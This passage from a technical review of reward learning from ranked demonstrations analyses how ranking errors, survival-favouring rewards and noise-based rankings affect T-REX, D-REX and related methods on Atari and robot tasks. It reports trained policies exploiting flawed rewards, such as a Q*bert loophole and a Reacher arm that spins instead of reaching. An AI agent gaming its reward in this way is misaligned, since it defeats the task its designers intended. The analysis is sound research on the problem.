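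Brown and colleagues attribute the Enduro failure to noisy labels. Those labels were hard to distinguish from guesses, since random labelling would get at least 34 of 58 pairs right about 12 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the equivalent Beam Rider result. But T-REX also compared nearly complete games on Enduro and short snippets on every other game, so the extra wrong labels may not fully explain the failure.

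Pong and Seaquest are more closely matched, with about 20 percent of the labels wrong on each, yet T-REX beat the best demonstration on Seaquest and scored seven points below it on Pong. No single error threshold can explain the results for all games, because it would have to be below 20.4 percent for Pong and above 37 percent for Beam Rider. Without Pong and Hero, a threshold between 37 and 41 percent would fit, but only because Enduro is the one remaining failure.

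Brown and colleagues tested each game only with correct rankings and with one set of crowd labels, so the experiment does not locate the failure point for any individual game. For errors like the crowd's, the failure point is probably between 0 and 20 percent on Pong and between 0 and 41 percent on Enduro. On the five successful games, it is probably above the crowd's error rate.

Part of the difference comes from how far T-REX outscored the best demonstration when its rankings were correct. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, this lead was only four points. On Seaquest it was 147 points, and the policy trained on crowd rankings lost 92 of them, so somewhat worse labels might have left it below the best demonstration. On Space Invaders the policy lost only 27 points of a 433-point lead. On Enduro, however, it fell below the best demonstration even though the lead with correct rankings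 was large.

Small differences between the two T-REX columns are weak evidence about the effect of labeling errors. On Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, T-REX scored higher with the crowd's labels than with correct ones. Wrong labels are unlikely to have helped on three games, so these differences more plausibly come from chance variation between training runs.

No later study appears to have repeated this experiment. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collected more crowd judgements, covering 30 tasks, on a labelling platform that also supports Atari games. But it filtered out noisy labels in two rounds and trained policies on fixed datasets, without letting the agent practise, so its results do not show how T-REX responds to crowd errors.

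### Failures that start with the task

T-REX scored zero on Hero even with correct rankings, so the game provides no evidence about ranking errors. The player has to find a way through a maze, blow up walls, destroy enemies and rescue people. Brown and colleagues suggest that T-REX failed because of this complexity and because the learned reward extrapolated poorly.

T-REX showed the same pattern when it was trained on correctly ranked games played by human novices. It beat the best human demonstration on Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. But it scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and 550.7 on Ms Pacman, where the best novice scored 1,360. Both of these games involve mazes and several competing goals.

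Crowley and colleagues attribute the failures on Hero and Montezuma's Revenge partly to the difficulty of comparing different stages of a long game. Kim and colleagues point out a related limit of ranking methods, which need one demonstration to be strictly better than the other. If two players are equally good overall but are strong at different parts of the task, a ranking cannot record what each does well.

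Even with correct rankings, the reward learned for Pong overfitted the poor demonstrations and favoured long games that neither side won or lost by much. The resulting policy lost by two points on average, which was better than the demonstrations, which lost by at least six. The rule that the better snippet must start no earlier than the worse one may have contributed. This is an inference from Crowley and colleagues' criticism of the rule, and they did not test that criticism on Pong.

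### A reward for staying alive

Beam Rider is the most impressive result in the table and the hardest to explain by the ranking alone. If its errors were independent flips, the factor of 1/(1 − 2p)² derived earlier means its 54 labels would carry less information than four correct ones. The crowd's mistakes probably did less harm than random flips, because people mostly confuse demonstrations of similar quality. Even so, T-REX did about as well as it did with a perfect ranking, which suggests that something other than the labels contributed.

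One possible explanation is the sigmoid applied to the learned reward. Its output is always positive, so the agent earns reward at every step until the game ends, whatever the network has learned. This favours good play in games where good players survive longer.

The effect can outweigh a reward that ranks states backwards. Suppose good play lasts 2,000 steps with a reward of 0.4 per step after the sigmoid, and bad play lasts 1,000 steps with a reward of 0.6. Ignoring discounting, the total reward is 800 for good play and 600 for bad play. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward at every step would change these totals to −200 and 100, so the agent would prefer bad play.

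The ranking loss does not determine this constant, because adding the same amount to every state's reward raises the predicted returns of two equally long snippets equally and leaves the loss unchanged. The sigmoid therefore adds an incentive to survive that does not come from the ranking.

Researchers have documented this problem in other methods. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), a paper on imitation methods related to GAIL, explains that an always-positive reward suits tasks where the goal is to survive, but in other tasks the agent can keep collecting it without attempting what the expert demonstrated. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) isolated the effect with two tiny tasks in which the agent can continue or end the attempt early. Each step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the +1 task but did worse than random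 in the −1 task. A third implementation had the opposite bias.

The developers of imitation, a software library for reward learning, warn that on some common test tasks an algorithm can succeed by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative. By default, the library blocks several methods from training on tasks whose attempts vary in length.

### What a constant reward achieves

In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues tested whether the sigmoid alone could explain their results. They trained agents on seven of the Atari games with the same set-up as D-REX, except that the reward was a constant +1 per step, which contains no information from demonstrations or rankings.

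| Game | Constant reward | D-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | T-REX with crowd rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,583.5 | 7,220 | 2,216 | 3,457.2 |
| Q\*bert | 17,073.75 | 22,543.8 | 850 | 66,082 |
| Breakout | 68.85 | 94.7 | 59 | 253.2 |
| Space Invaders | 624 | 1,122.5 | 930 | 1,005.3 |
| Pong | −5.3 | −9.5 | 14 | −13.0 |
| Seaquest | 1 | 801 | 720 | 655.3 |
| Enduro | 0 | 247.9 | 134 | 0.03 |

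The constant reward beat D-REX's best demonstration on Beam Rider, Q\*bert and Breakout. Brown and colleagues explain that it failed completely on Enduro and Seaquest because an agent can make those games last indefinitely by doing nothing. D-REX scored higher than the constant reward on every game except Pong, so its learned reward did more than encourage survival.

The two papers used different demonstrations, so a score that beats the best demonstration in one may not do so in the other. The constant-reward agents used no demonstrations, however, so their scores are a rough baseline for T-REX too. They beat the best T-REX demonstration on five games: Beam Rider, Q\*bert, Breakout and, very narrowly, Space Invaders and Pong. T-REX with crowd rankings also succeeded on five games, the same ones except with Seaquest instead of Pong.

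Some of T-REX's apparent tolerance may therefore have nothing to do with the ranking. This is an inference from comparing the two papers, and neither tests it directly. It is most plausible for Beam Rider, where the constant reward outscored T-REX whether T-REX was trained on the crowd rankings or the correct ones. Q\*bert is also poor evidence of tolerance, because the T-REX policy learned to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration contained, and the D-REX policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

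On Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, T-REX with crowd rankings scored well above the constant reward. The gap was clearest on Seaquest, where T-REX scored 655.3 points and the constant reward scored 1. Seaquest had 19.6 percent wrong labels, the highest error rate among the T-REX successes in this experiment that are hard to attribute to survival or a loophole. The rule about snippet starting points could still have helped.

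There is also evidence that rewards learned on Beam Rider can capture more than survival. In their 2020 work on Bayesian reward inference, Brown and colleagues recorded a good human game, a bad one, one in which the player sought out enemy bullets, and one in which the player moved and fired but avoided hitting anything. A reward learned from preferences ranked all four correctly, so it could distinguish shooting down aliens from flying around and firing. But this does not show that the reward learned from the crowd's labels could make the same distinction, or that the policy needed it to.

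Because of survival incentives, agents trained with D-REX also sometimes sat at the start screen to collect a stream of small rewards. Brown and colleagues prevented this by adding four recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranking them below all the others.

A direct test would train T-REX on the same games with a constant reward and with randomly shuffled labels, and compare the results with those from the crowd's labels. These controls matter because a policy can do well even when its reward carries no information. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced every reward with zero or another constant. On many standard tasks that train a policy from a fixed dataset, the policy did about as well as with the true reward, or better.

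The cause is different in offline reinforcement learning, where algorithms learn from a fixed dataset. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies with zero, random and even reversed rewards, and these often outperformed the policy that collected the data. Offline algorithms avoid actions that lead to unfamiliar states, so they stay close to recorded behaviour, which works well if the recordings favour good behaviour. This protection could make methods such as TROFI appear more tolerant of ranking errors than their learned rewards are. T-REX agents on Atari do not have it because they practise in the game.

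### How much reward error a poor demonstrator allows

D-REX's sufficient condition for beating the average demonstration, introduced earlier, offers another way to think about differences between tasks:

optimal return − average demonstration return > d + 2e/(1 − γ)

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall, which is how much less true return the average demonstration earns than the best possible policy. The right side is an upper limit on the trained policy's shortfall. If the left side is larger, the trained policy must be better than the demonstrator.

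The proof splits the trained policy's shortfall into two parts. The first is the difference between the optimal and trained policies' returns under the learned reward, which is a weighted sum of features. The theorem assumes that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so this part cannot exceed d, the largest difference between the two policies in the discounted total of any one feature.

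The second part comes from errors in the learned reward. If no state's reward is wrong by more than e, the worst case is that the learned reward is e too low in every state the optimal policy visits and e too high in every state the trained policy visits. The comparison between the two policies is then off by 2e per step. The discount weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the total is at most 2e/(1 − γ).

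For example, suppose the optimal return is 80, d is 10 and γ is 0.99, so the condition becomes "shortfall > 10 + 200e".

| Average demonstration return | Demonstrator's shortfall | Reward error per state must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 72 | 8 | no guarantee |

The worst demonstrator allows four times as much reward error as the middling one. With the best demonstrator, even a perfect reward provides no guarantee, because d alone exceeds the shortfall.

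The same proof works for the best demonstration if its return replaces the average return. If the demonstrations in the first row average 30 and the best one reaches 45, the shortfall of the best one is 35 and the permitted error falls from 0.20 to 0.125.

The condition can be stricter than necessary. In a task that never ends, a reward that is 0.1 too high in every state leads to exactly the same behaviour as the true reward, yet its e of 0.1 adds 20 to the right side. An intermediate line of the proof avoids this by replacing 2e with the difference between the largest and smallest errors, which is zero here. In a game that can end, the error is 0.1 during play and zero afterwards, so the term becomes 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10. This reflects a real effect, since the extra 0.1 per step rewards survival.

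How far the demonstrator fell short does not distinguish the Atari games where T-REX succeeded with crowd rankings from those where it failed. An appendix to Brown and colleagues' T-REX paper lists the much better demonstrations that an earlier method used. The best T-REX demonstration scored about 7 percent as much as those on Beam Rider, 10 percent on Enduro and 13 percent on Hero. All three games left plenty of room for improvement, but T-REX with crowd rankings succeeded only on Beam Rider.

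The explanation must therefore involve the learned reward or the policy trained on it. A less accurate reward usually leads to a policy that behaves less like the optimal one, so d and e, the two terms on the right of the condition, tend to increase together. As a result, the same error rate can use up very different amounts of the margin on two games, depending on which pairs the workers misjudged and what the network learned from them.

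## Errors in rankings taken from training order or injected noise

Attempts at a task can be ranked without anyone judging them. Brown and colleagues tested T-REX with rankings taken from training order, which assume that a learner's later attempts are better than its earlier ones. They built D-REX on rankings taken from injected noise, which assume that a policy performs worse as more of its actions are random. Both kinds of ranking contain errors, and the learner or the noise, rather than an experimenter, determines how many there are and where they fall.

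### Ranking a learner by time

Brown and colleagues sorted each set of the same robot demonstrations from the earliest trajectory to the latest, instead of by true return, and trained T-REX on that order. The table gives average distances in metres, with standard deviations over 25 trials of five trained policies. The last column is calculated.

| Task | Demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, true order | T-REX, training order | Change |
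|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 9 | 3.70 | 15.13 ± 3.21 | 10.66 ± 3.76 | −30% |
| Hopper | 12 | 5.40 | 10.10 ± 1.68 | 11.41 ± 0.56 | +13% |
| Hopper | 18 | 7.95 | 15.80 ± 0.37 | 11.17 ± 0.60 | −29% |
| HalfCheetah | 9 | 12.52 | 46.90 ± 1.89 | 51.39 ± 4.52 | +10% |
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 44.98 | 61.56 ± 10.96 | 54.90 ± 2.29 | −11% |
| HalfCheetah | 24 | 89.87 | 143.40 ± 3.84 | 154.67 ± 57.43 | +8% |
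| Ant | 12 | 1.56 | 4.93 ± 2.86 | 5.55 ± 5.86 | +13% |
| Ant | 40 | 54.64 | 7.34 ± 2.50 | 1.28 ± 0.28 | −83% |

When demonstrations were ranked by training order, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight settings, the same seven as with the true ranking. Its agent travelled further than with the true ranking in four settings and less far in the other four.

The clearest loss among the seven successes was on Hopper with 18 demonstrations, where neither average varied much between trials. T-REX's lead over the best demonstration shrank there from 7.85 metres to 3.22. GAIL, which uses no ranking, travelled 12.63 metres on the same set, further than the 11.17 of T-REX with training order, so the training order gave no visible advantage over having no ranking. Brown and colleagues write that the training-order policies outperformed GAIL everywhere except on the larger Ant set, but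 by their own figures this Hopper set is also an exception.

Averages can also hide failures. On HalfCheetah with 24 demonstrations, the standard deviation is 57.43 metres, 15 times as large as with the true order. Four policies that travelled 183 metres and one that travelled 40 would produce about the reported average and standard deviation, and the fifth would have travelled far less than the best demonstration. On the larger Ant set, T-REX already failed with the true order, so the further drop from 7.34 metres to 1.28 does not show how many ranking errors cause failure.

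The paper does not report how many pairs the training order ranked incorrectly, so its results cannot be compared with the 15 percent from the swap test. On some robots, the training order may have been nearly correct.

### A learner that collapses

Reinforcement learning improves a policy unevenly. A bad update can ruin a working policy, and recovery can take several more updates.

Suppose a researcher saves 12 policies during training. The first travels one metre, the second two metres, and so on, but policies 7 and 8 fall over almost at once and cover only 0.2 and 0.4 metres. Training order ranks both of them above the first six policies, which all travel farther, so 12 of the 66 pairs (18 percent) are in the wrong order.

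The error rate is close to the highest at which Brown and colleagues called T-REX relatively robust, but the mistakes are larger. The wrongly ordered trajectories differ by 3.2 metres on average and by up to 5.8 metres, whereas adjacent swaps mostly reverse trajectories one or two places apart, which usually differ by one or two metres in this example.

How a collapse affects the learned reward depends on what the reward can represent. In this example, a reward that can depend only on distance still favours greater distance. The differences in distance add up to about 295 metres over the correctly ordered pairs and 38 metres over the wrongly ordered ones, so the ranking loss is lowest when the weight on distance is positive.

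A neural network also receives the robot's posture. Lying on the ground occurs only in trajectories 7 and 8, so the network can fit the training order exactly by giving this posture a higher reward than the first six gaits and a lower one than the last four. Fast running still gets the highest reward, so the trained policy may beat the best demonstration. A collapse of the same length is more dangerous if it happens later in training.

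| Policies that collapse | Wrong pairs out of 66 | Pair error rate | Rank given to lying on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 3% | above one of the ten working policies |
| 7 and 8 | 12 | 18% | above six of them |
| 11 and 12 | 20 | 30% | above all ten |

In the last row, a reward that fits the order would teach the robot to lie down.

Brown and colleagues chose their demonstrations in a way that could have made late collapses more influential. They first selected the trajectories with the lowest true returns, then sorted those by time. A policy that collapsed late in training would enter the set because of its low return, while the good policies saved just before and after it would not. Its trajectory would then probably be the latest in the set and be ranked best. If the worst of nine demonstrations comes last, 8 of the 36 pairs are wrong, or 22 percent. The paper does not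 report whether this happened. Someone without access to true returns would have to keep every trajectory, and better trajectories would then usually follow a brief collapse.

### How D-REX ranks by noise

D-REX trains a clone to imitate the demonstrator, which requires the recorded actions as well as the states, whereas T-REX needs only the states. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues used one 1,000-step demonstration for each robot and ten demonstrations for each Atari game.

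The clone then performs the task many times, and at every step a random action replaces its choice with probability ε, the noise rate. For the robots, Brown and colleagues used 20 rates from 0 to 0.95 and recorded five trajectories at each. For Atari, they used five rates: 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. D-REX ranks trajectories with lower noise rates as better, treats those with the same rate as equal, and trains T-REX on these rankings.

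This ranking is correct only if the clone is better than random behaviour and becomes worse as noise increases. Brown and colleagues support the second assumption by counting mistakes. If the clone chooses the best action with probability β, and a random action is almost never the best one, the expected number of mistakes in T steps is

T(1 − β(1 − ε))

With β = 0.6 and 1,000 steps, the clone makes 400 mistakes without noise, 580 at a noise rate of 0.3, and 1,000 when every action is random. The number of mistakes always rises with the noise rate, but the return does not necessarily fall. For example, a hopper may fall over after one wrong action on landing but may be little affected by several in mid-air.

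Brown and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the noisy clone can fall behind an expert, accounting for mistakes that lead to further mistakes. The bound gets looser as noise increases, so a noisier clone could earn less, but the theorem does not prove that it does.

Experiments on Hopper, HalfCheetah and seven Atari games give more direct support. The clone's average return fell almost steadily as the noise rate rose, until it reached the level of random play. At each noise rate, the average covered five trajectories on Hopper and HalfCheetah and 20 on Atari.

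### When returns overlap

Even if the average return falls with each increase in noise, individual trajectories can be ranked in the wrong order, because a lucky attempt with many random actions can earn more than an unlucky one with few.

Suppose returns at each of two noise rates follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, and the averages are D standard deviations apart. The difference between one return from each group then has an average of D and a standard deviation of √2. The label is wrong if this difference falls below zero, which has probability

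Φ(−D/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averages one standard deviation apart give an error rate of 24 percent, and averages two apart give 8 percent. At half a standard deviation the rate is 36 percent, and at three it is about 2 percent.

Overlap does less damage than a collapse in training order. When the average returns at two noise rates are one standard deviation apart, about 76 percent of the labels between them are still correct. D-REX can record more trajectories to make that majority more reliable, whereas training order provides only one trajectory from each saved policy. However, overlap errors are not independent, because one very lucky trajectory at a high noise rate can cause many wrong labels.

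### Discarding pairs with similar noise

Brown and colleagues report that, in D-REX's robot experiments, dropping pairs whose noise rates differ by less than 0.3 made reward learning more stable. To see how much this can help, suppose the average return falls linearly by five standard deviations as the noise rate goes from 0 to 1. These figures are illustrative.

| Difference in noise rate | Gap between average returns (standard deviations) | Wrong labels |
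|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 43% |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 30% |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | under 0.1% |

The 20 noise rates form 190 pairs. Without the filter, 17 percent of the labels across these pairs would be wrong. The filter removes 85 pairs, which contain 45 percent of the labels but 82 percent of the wrong ones, and the error rate among the remaining labels is just under 6 percent.

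The filter depends on noise rates, not returns, so it helps less if returns are flat over a range of noise rates. If a robot falls over immediately at every rate from 0.5 upwards, its returns at 0.5 and 0.9 are about the same, but the filter keeps the pair. Ten of the 105 remaining pairs would lie entirely within this range, and about half of their labels would be wrong, which would add about five percentage points to the error rate.

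Ranking trajectories by injected noise always orders them correctly by noise level, but their order by return is a guess. The network can therefore learn to penalise random actions themselves, such as jerky movements. Brown and colleagues rely on this, since they expect features that are common in noisy trajectories to be bad, as jerky movement probably is for a hopper.

A consistent fault in the demonstrations is a more serious problem. If the demonstrator always drags one foot, the clone will drag it too, and random actions will interrupt the habit. Dragging would then be most common in the trajectories with the least noise, so D-REX could learn to reward it even if every pair of trajectories were in the correct order. This is an inference from the procedure, not an experimental result. *Imitating the Imperfect* raises a related objection to another method that models poor demonstrators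 as partly random, arguing that real demonstrators may struggle with particular skills without acting randomly overall.

### When noise does not make behaviour worse

The same 2026 paper criticises D-REX for assuming that performance falls steadily as noise increases, and argues that this may not be true in more complex tasks. The paper does not measure how often the assumption fails.

The D-REX paper contains a small example of such a failure. Clones of Atari players often got stuck if they never acted randomly. In Breakout, for instance, a clone that had lost the ball might never press the button that launches a new one. A little noise got them moving again, so Brown and colleagues set the lowest noise rate on Atari to 0.02 instead of zero.

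Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, give two further reasons for doubt. First, noise matters only if it occurs at an important moment. If a robot stands idle for the first two seconds, random actions do much less harm then than during a manoeuvre. Second, random behaviour is not the worst possible. A HalfCheetah that acts randomly can be expected to stay roughly where it is, while one that runs backwards earns less. Adding noise to a clone that runs backwards could therefore bring it closer to standing still and raise its return, which would reverse the ranking.

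D-REX can still work when the clone is poor. In the D-REX paper's HalfCheetah experiment, the clone averaged −115.9 points, compared with 187.7 for the demonstration, but the policy trained on the learned reward averaged 972.9.

A reversal in the average returns at two noise rates is worse than overlap because it makes most labels comparing the two rates wrong, and recording more trajectories does not correct this. On Atari, each pair of noise rates supplies a tenth of the trajectory labels, so one reversed pair would make close to 10 percent of all labels wrong if the returns at the two rates barely overlapped.

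### How accurately the learned reward ranks trajectories

*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* compared D-REX with a new method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR). To examine how noise affects performance, the researchers added it to well-trained policies on five Atari games and five robot tasks. An S-shaped curve fit the resulting fall in average return with a mean R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit. The curve implied by D-REX's ranking loss had a mean R² of 0.812.

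An S-shaped curve still falls throughout, so this result supports the order D-REX assumes; the criticism concerns the spacing of the predicted returns. If three trajectories have noise rates of 0, 1 and 100 percent, and the predicted returns of the first and last are fixed, the ranking loss is lowest when the middle one's return is exactly halfway between them. A noise rate of 50 percent would give the same result, although a trajectory with 1 percent noise should be almost as good as one with none. The proof assumes each predicted return can be set independently. A real network adds up rewards for individual states, so two trajectories that pass through nearly the same states will get nearly the same total, and the distortion is probably smaller in practice.

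SSRR estimates the S-shaped curve and trains the reward to reproduce the curve's values instead of only the ranking. It gets its first reward estimate from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL that learns a reward along with a policy. A variant called Noisy-AIRL also trains that first reward on deliberately randomised behaviour.

The table shows how often each learned reward put trajectories in the right order, and how closely its predicted returns correlated with the true ones. The correlations are averages over five datasets.

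| Task | D-REX, ranking accuracy | SSRR, ranking accuracy | D-REX, correlation with its own clones' data | D-REX, correlation with Noisy-AIRL data | SSRR, correlation with Noisy-AIRL data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 79.4% | 87.5% | 0.845 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | 80.2% | 85.4% | −0.023 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 68.1% | 88.0% | 0.621 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

The accuracies are for the learned reward, not its training labels, so an accuracy of 68.1 percent on Ant does not mean that noise put 31.9 percent of the training pairs in the wrong order. A network can average out wrong labels and become more accurate than the labels were, or it can learn from correct labels and still rank new trajectories incorrectly.

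On Hopper, D-REX's reward had almost no correlation with the true reward when D-REX trained on trajectories from its own behavior-cloned policies. SSRR did equally badly on the same trajectories, with a correlation of −0.050. Both methods did well on trajectories from AIRL or Noisy-AIRL, and D-REX reached a correlation of 0.797 with ordinary AIRL. The failure therefore came mainly from the cloned policies' trajectories, not from the ranking loss. The ranking accuracy of 80.2 percent is hard to reconcile with a correlation near zero, so it probably belongs to a reward trained on other data.

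The researchers had changed Hopper and Ant so that an attempt continued after the robot fell. In the usual version of Hopper, a fall ends the attempt, so the return depends almost entirely on how long the attempt lasts, and even a constant reward would correlate almost perfectly with the return. The change made the comparison stricter, but it may also have made D-REX's task harder, because if a clone falls early at every noise rate, all its trajectories mostly show a robot lying on the ground. The researchers did not test this explanation.

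### Policies trained on these rewards

D-REX's rewards were less accurate than SSRR's, but its policies achieved higher true returns than the best demonstration on all three robots.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

D-REX's largest relative gain was on Ant, where its ranking accuracy was lowest. Its policy earned 82 percent more than the best demonstration on Ant, 49 percent more on HalfCheetah and 26 percent more on Hopper. So ranking accuracy on recorded trajectories is a poor guide to which tasks D-REX will succeed on.

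These results overstate how well both methods typically perform, because the researchers learned five rewards with each method and trained a policy only on the one that correlated best with the true reward. The reward they selected for Ant may also have ranked trajectories more accurately than the 68.1 percent reported for the method.

The original D-REX result on Hopper has a similar weakness. The policy averaged 2,072 points, compared with 1,167.9 for the best demonstration, but attempts varied widely (standard deviation 1,574.2), and the average comes from the best of three training runs. GAIL averaged 2,700.2 on the same task, so beating the best demonstration is again weak evidence of an accurate ranking.

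Neither the original D-REX experiments nor the comparison with SSRR included deliberately corrupted labels, so they don't show how many ranking errors D-REX tolerates before it fails, or how much its ordinary ranking mistakes hurt performance. In a simulator the true return of every noisy trajectory is available, so relabelling the same trajectories in their true order would directly measure the effect of those ordinary mistakes.

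### Ranking weaker imitators

In S3RR, a modification of SSRR, Chen and colleagues tried to avoid the problems of random actions by training several imitators to differ in quality. One version gave the imitators fewer demonstrations, another gave them smaller networks, and a third penalised large network weights more heavily. Each version assumes that a stronger restriction makes the imitator worse.

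The third version includes a measured case where this kind of assumption fails. The penalty had five settings from 0.01 to 100. Imitators performed well at settings of 1 and 100 but acted randomly at 10. A ranking by penalty would put the good imitator at 100 below the random one at 10, so it would get at least one of the ten pairs of settings in the wrong order.

Chen and colleagues then trained policies on the learned rewards. The correlations are averages over five trials, and each return comes from a policy trained on the reward with the highest correlation.

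| Handicap | HalfCheetah, correlation | HalfCheetah, return | Ant, correlation | Ant, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| Heavier weight penalty | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |

The best demonstration earned 1,246 points on HalfCheetah and 1,559 on Ant. Two versions easily beat it on HalfCheetah, but none did on Ant. Chen and colleagues suggest that lower correlations may explain the failures on Ant, but the version with fewer demonstrations reached a correlation above 0.93 on both robots and still produced policies worse than the average demonstration. A learned reward can agree closely with the true one on recorded trajectories and still produce a poor policy when used for training.

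## Later corruption tests on rewards learned from trajectory comparisons

A reward network trained on partly wrong comparisons can rank new trajectories almost perfectly, yet a policy trained on its reward can still fail. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this by corrupting comparisons and training policies on the resulting rewards. Brown, the first author of the T-REX paper, is a coauthor. The networks use the same ranking loss as T-REX but compare whole trajectories, so there is no cropping error.

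### High accuracy, poor policies

Tien and colleagues mixed random actions into a well-trained policy at six noise rates, much as D-REX does with its cloned policy. They recorded 40, 120 or 324 trajectories and used the true reward to label every possible pair, which gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. Their main tasks were Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target, and two tasks in which a robot arm helps a person, one by feeding them and the other by scratching an itch.

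They then simulated raters with four kinds of fault, following B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark by Lee and colleagues. The definitions of "mistake" and "skip" determine their error rates.

| Fault | What the simulated rater does | Pair error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | reverses each label with a probability of 10 percent | 10% |
| Stochastic | chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula | 2.7 to 2.9% |
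| Myopic | gives less weight to early rewards | not reported |
| Skip | declines to compare two poor trajectories | 0% |

Policies became much worse while accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high. With the stochastic and skip faults, accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect rater. Some networks with 99.5 percent validation accuracy led to worse policies than networks that were trained on less data and had 98.5 percent accuracy. Tien and colleagues plot the policies' scores but do not tabulate them.

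The skip result especially shows the limits of stating tolerance as a percentage of wrong pairs. A rater who skips pairs of poor trajectories gives no wrong labels, but the network never learns how bad behaviours compare with one another. The stochastic rater makes few errors, mostly between trajectories with similar returns, but these errors also coincided with a large loss of performance.

The paper does not specify which dataset size its main noise experiment used. Its appendix gives further results for the medium and large sets, which have 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. More data appeared to make policies worse when labels were noisy, although the stochastic rater's error rate was nearly the same in both sets. Independent errors should average out as data grow, so this suggests that label noise was not the only problem.

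The tasks were indeed difficult even without noise. The table shows results with 52,326 correctly labelled comparisons, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

HalfCheetah was easier: a policy trained on a reward learned from 7,140 correct comparisons earned 2,968 points, compared with 3,447 for one trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues attribute this to HalfCheetah's simple reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. Hopper's reward is similarly simple, so T-REX may be less fragile on running robots than the failures on Reacher and feeding suggest.

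Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, ran a small test on HalfCheetah and Hopper. They trained ordinary ranking-loss rewards for 12 simulated users with different preferences about speed, energy use or height. Averaged over four settings, user satisfaction was 0.245 with correct comparisons and 0.251 with B-Pref noise. But their own method reached 0.379 with correct comparisons, so the ordinary rewards already served users poorly and satisfaction had less room to fall when noise was added.

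### How reinforcement learning exploits a small error

On Reacher, the trained arm folded up and spun instead of reaching for the target. Fast movement had been slightly more common in high-reward states in the training data, so the network learned a small positive weight on speed. The arm never moved fast enough in that data for the weight to matter much.

Suppose the learned reward at each step is −10 per metre from the target, plus 0.1 per radian per second of spin. If recorded distances go up to 0.4 metres and recorded speeds up to 5 radians per second, distance changes the reward by up to 4 points and speed by at most 0.5. This reward ranks most recorded trajectories correctly. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy tries faster movements. An arm spinning at 50 radians per second, 0.2 metres from the target, receives −2 + 5 = 3 points a step, while an arm resting on the target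 receives zero, so the policy learns to spin.

Held-out comparisons do not reveal the error because they come from the same kind of trajectories as the training data. Tien and colleagues checked this on the feeding task with EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states. On the recorded states, the reward learned from stochastic labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from correct labels (0.136 against 0.165). On states visited during reinforcement learning, it was farther from the true reward (0.164 against 0.130).

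Stochastic labels increased the measured gap between recorded and visited behaviour more when the network for the feeding task could see features that do not affect the true reward, such as joint angles. The gap rose from 4.7 to 13.2 with those features and from 7.0 to 8.0 without them. On Reacher with the large dataset, however, noisy labels slightly reduced the gap.

T-REX faces the same risk because a policy has to go beyond the recorded behaviour to beat the best demonstration. One possible remedy is to label the new policy's behaviour and retrain the reward. Tien and colleagues tried this for 50 rounds, adding comparisons with ten new trajectories each time, but the policies still performed poorly even though test error stayed very low.

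### Flipped labels when feedback continues

Several later methods collect comparisons throughout training, and most build on PEBBLE, which trains the reward with the plain ranking loss. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) flipped 10 to 30 percent of a simulated rater's correct labels on six tasks. The flips are independent, so the flip rate is also the expected pair error rate.

PEBBLE still did fairly well with 10 percent of the labels flipped. On Walker, a two-legged walking robot, it earned 749 points using 500 comparisons, compared with 877 when the labels were correct. On a button-pressing task, it succeeded in 93.1 percent of attempts using 10,000 comparisons, compared with 100 percent when the labels were correct. With 30 percent flipped, it did much worse on both tasks, even with twice as many comparisons. The table shows averages over five runs, with returns for the first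 two tasks and success rates for the others.

| Task | Comparisons at 30% flips | PEBBLE, correct labels | PEBBLE, 30% flips | PEBBLE with symmetric loss, 30% flips | RIME, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 1,000 | 877 | 431 | 453 | 741 |
| Quadruped | 4,000 | 620 | 125 | 246 | 301 |
| Button Press | 20,000 | 100% | 22.0% | 71.2% | 80.0% |
| Hammer | 80,000 | 37.5% | 8.6% | 17.8% | 58.5% |

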